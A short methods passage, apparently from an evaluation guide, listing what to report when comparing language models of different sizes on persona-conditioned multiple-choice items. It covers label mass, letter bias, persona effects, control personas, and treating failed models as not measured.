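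### What to report when comparing model sizes

All models in a size comparison should answer the same items, and the report should give the exact prompts and scoring rule. For each model, it should include at least:

- the median and lowest label mass, with and without the persona
- the average log-odds in each option order, and the letter bias calculated from them
- the number of items near 0, 0.5 and 1, with the cut-offs used
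- the persona effect in both log-odds and probabilities, with an error estimate that covers the choice of items and wordings
- the log-odds under the two control personas, and the persona effect as a share of the range between them
- the share of items on which the written reply agrees with the scored answer

Evidence for a trend with model size should also come from several models in more than one family, with each model's result shown separately, because models of the same size can differ in training and sharpness. If a model fails the label-mass check or does not respond to the control personas, the report should list it as not measured. Recording a score of 0.5 would make a failed test look like neutrality and could create a spurious trend with size.
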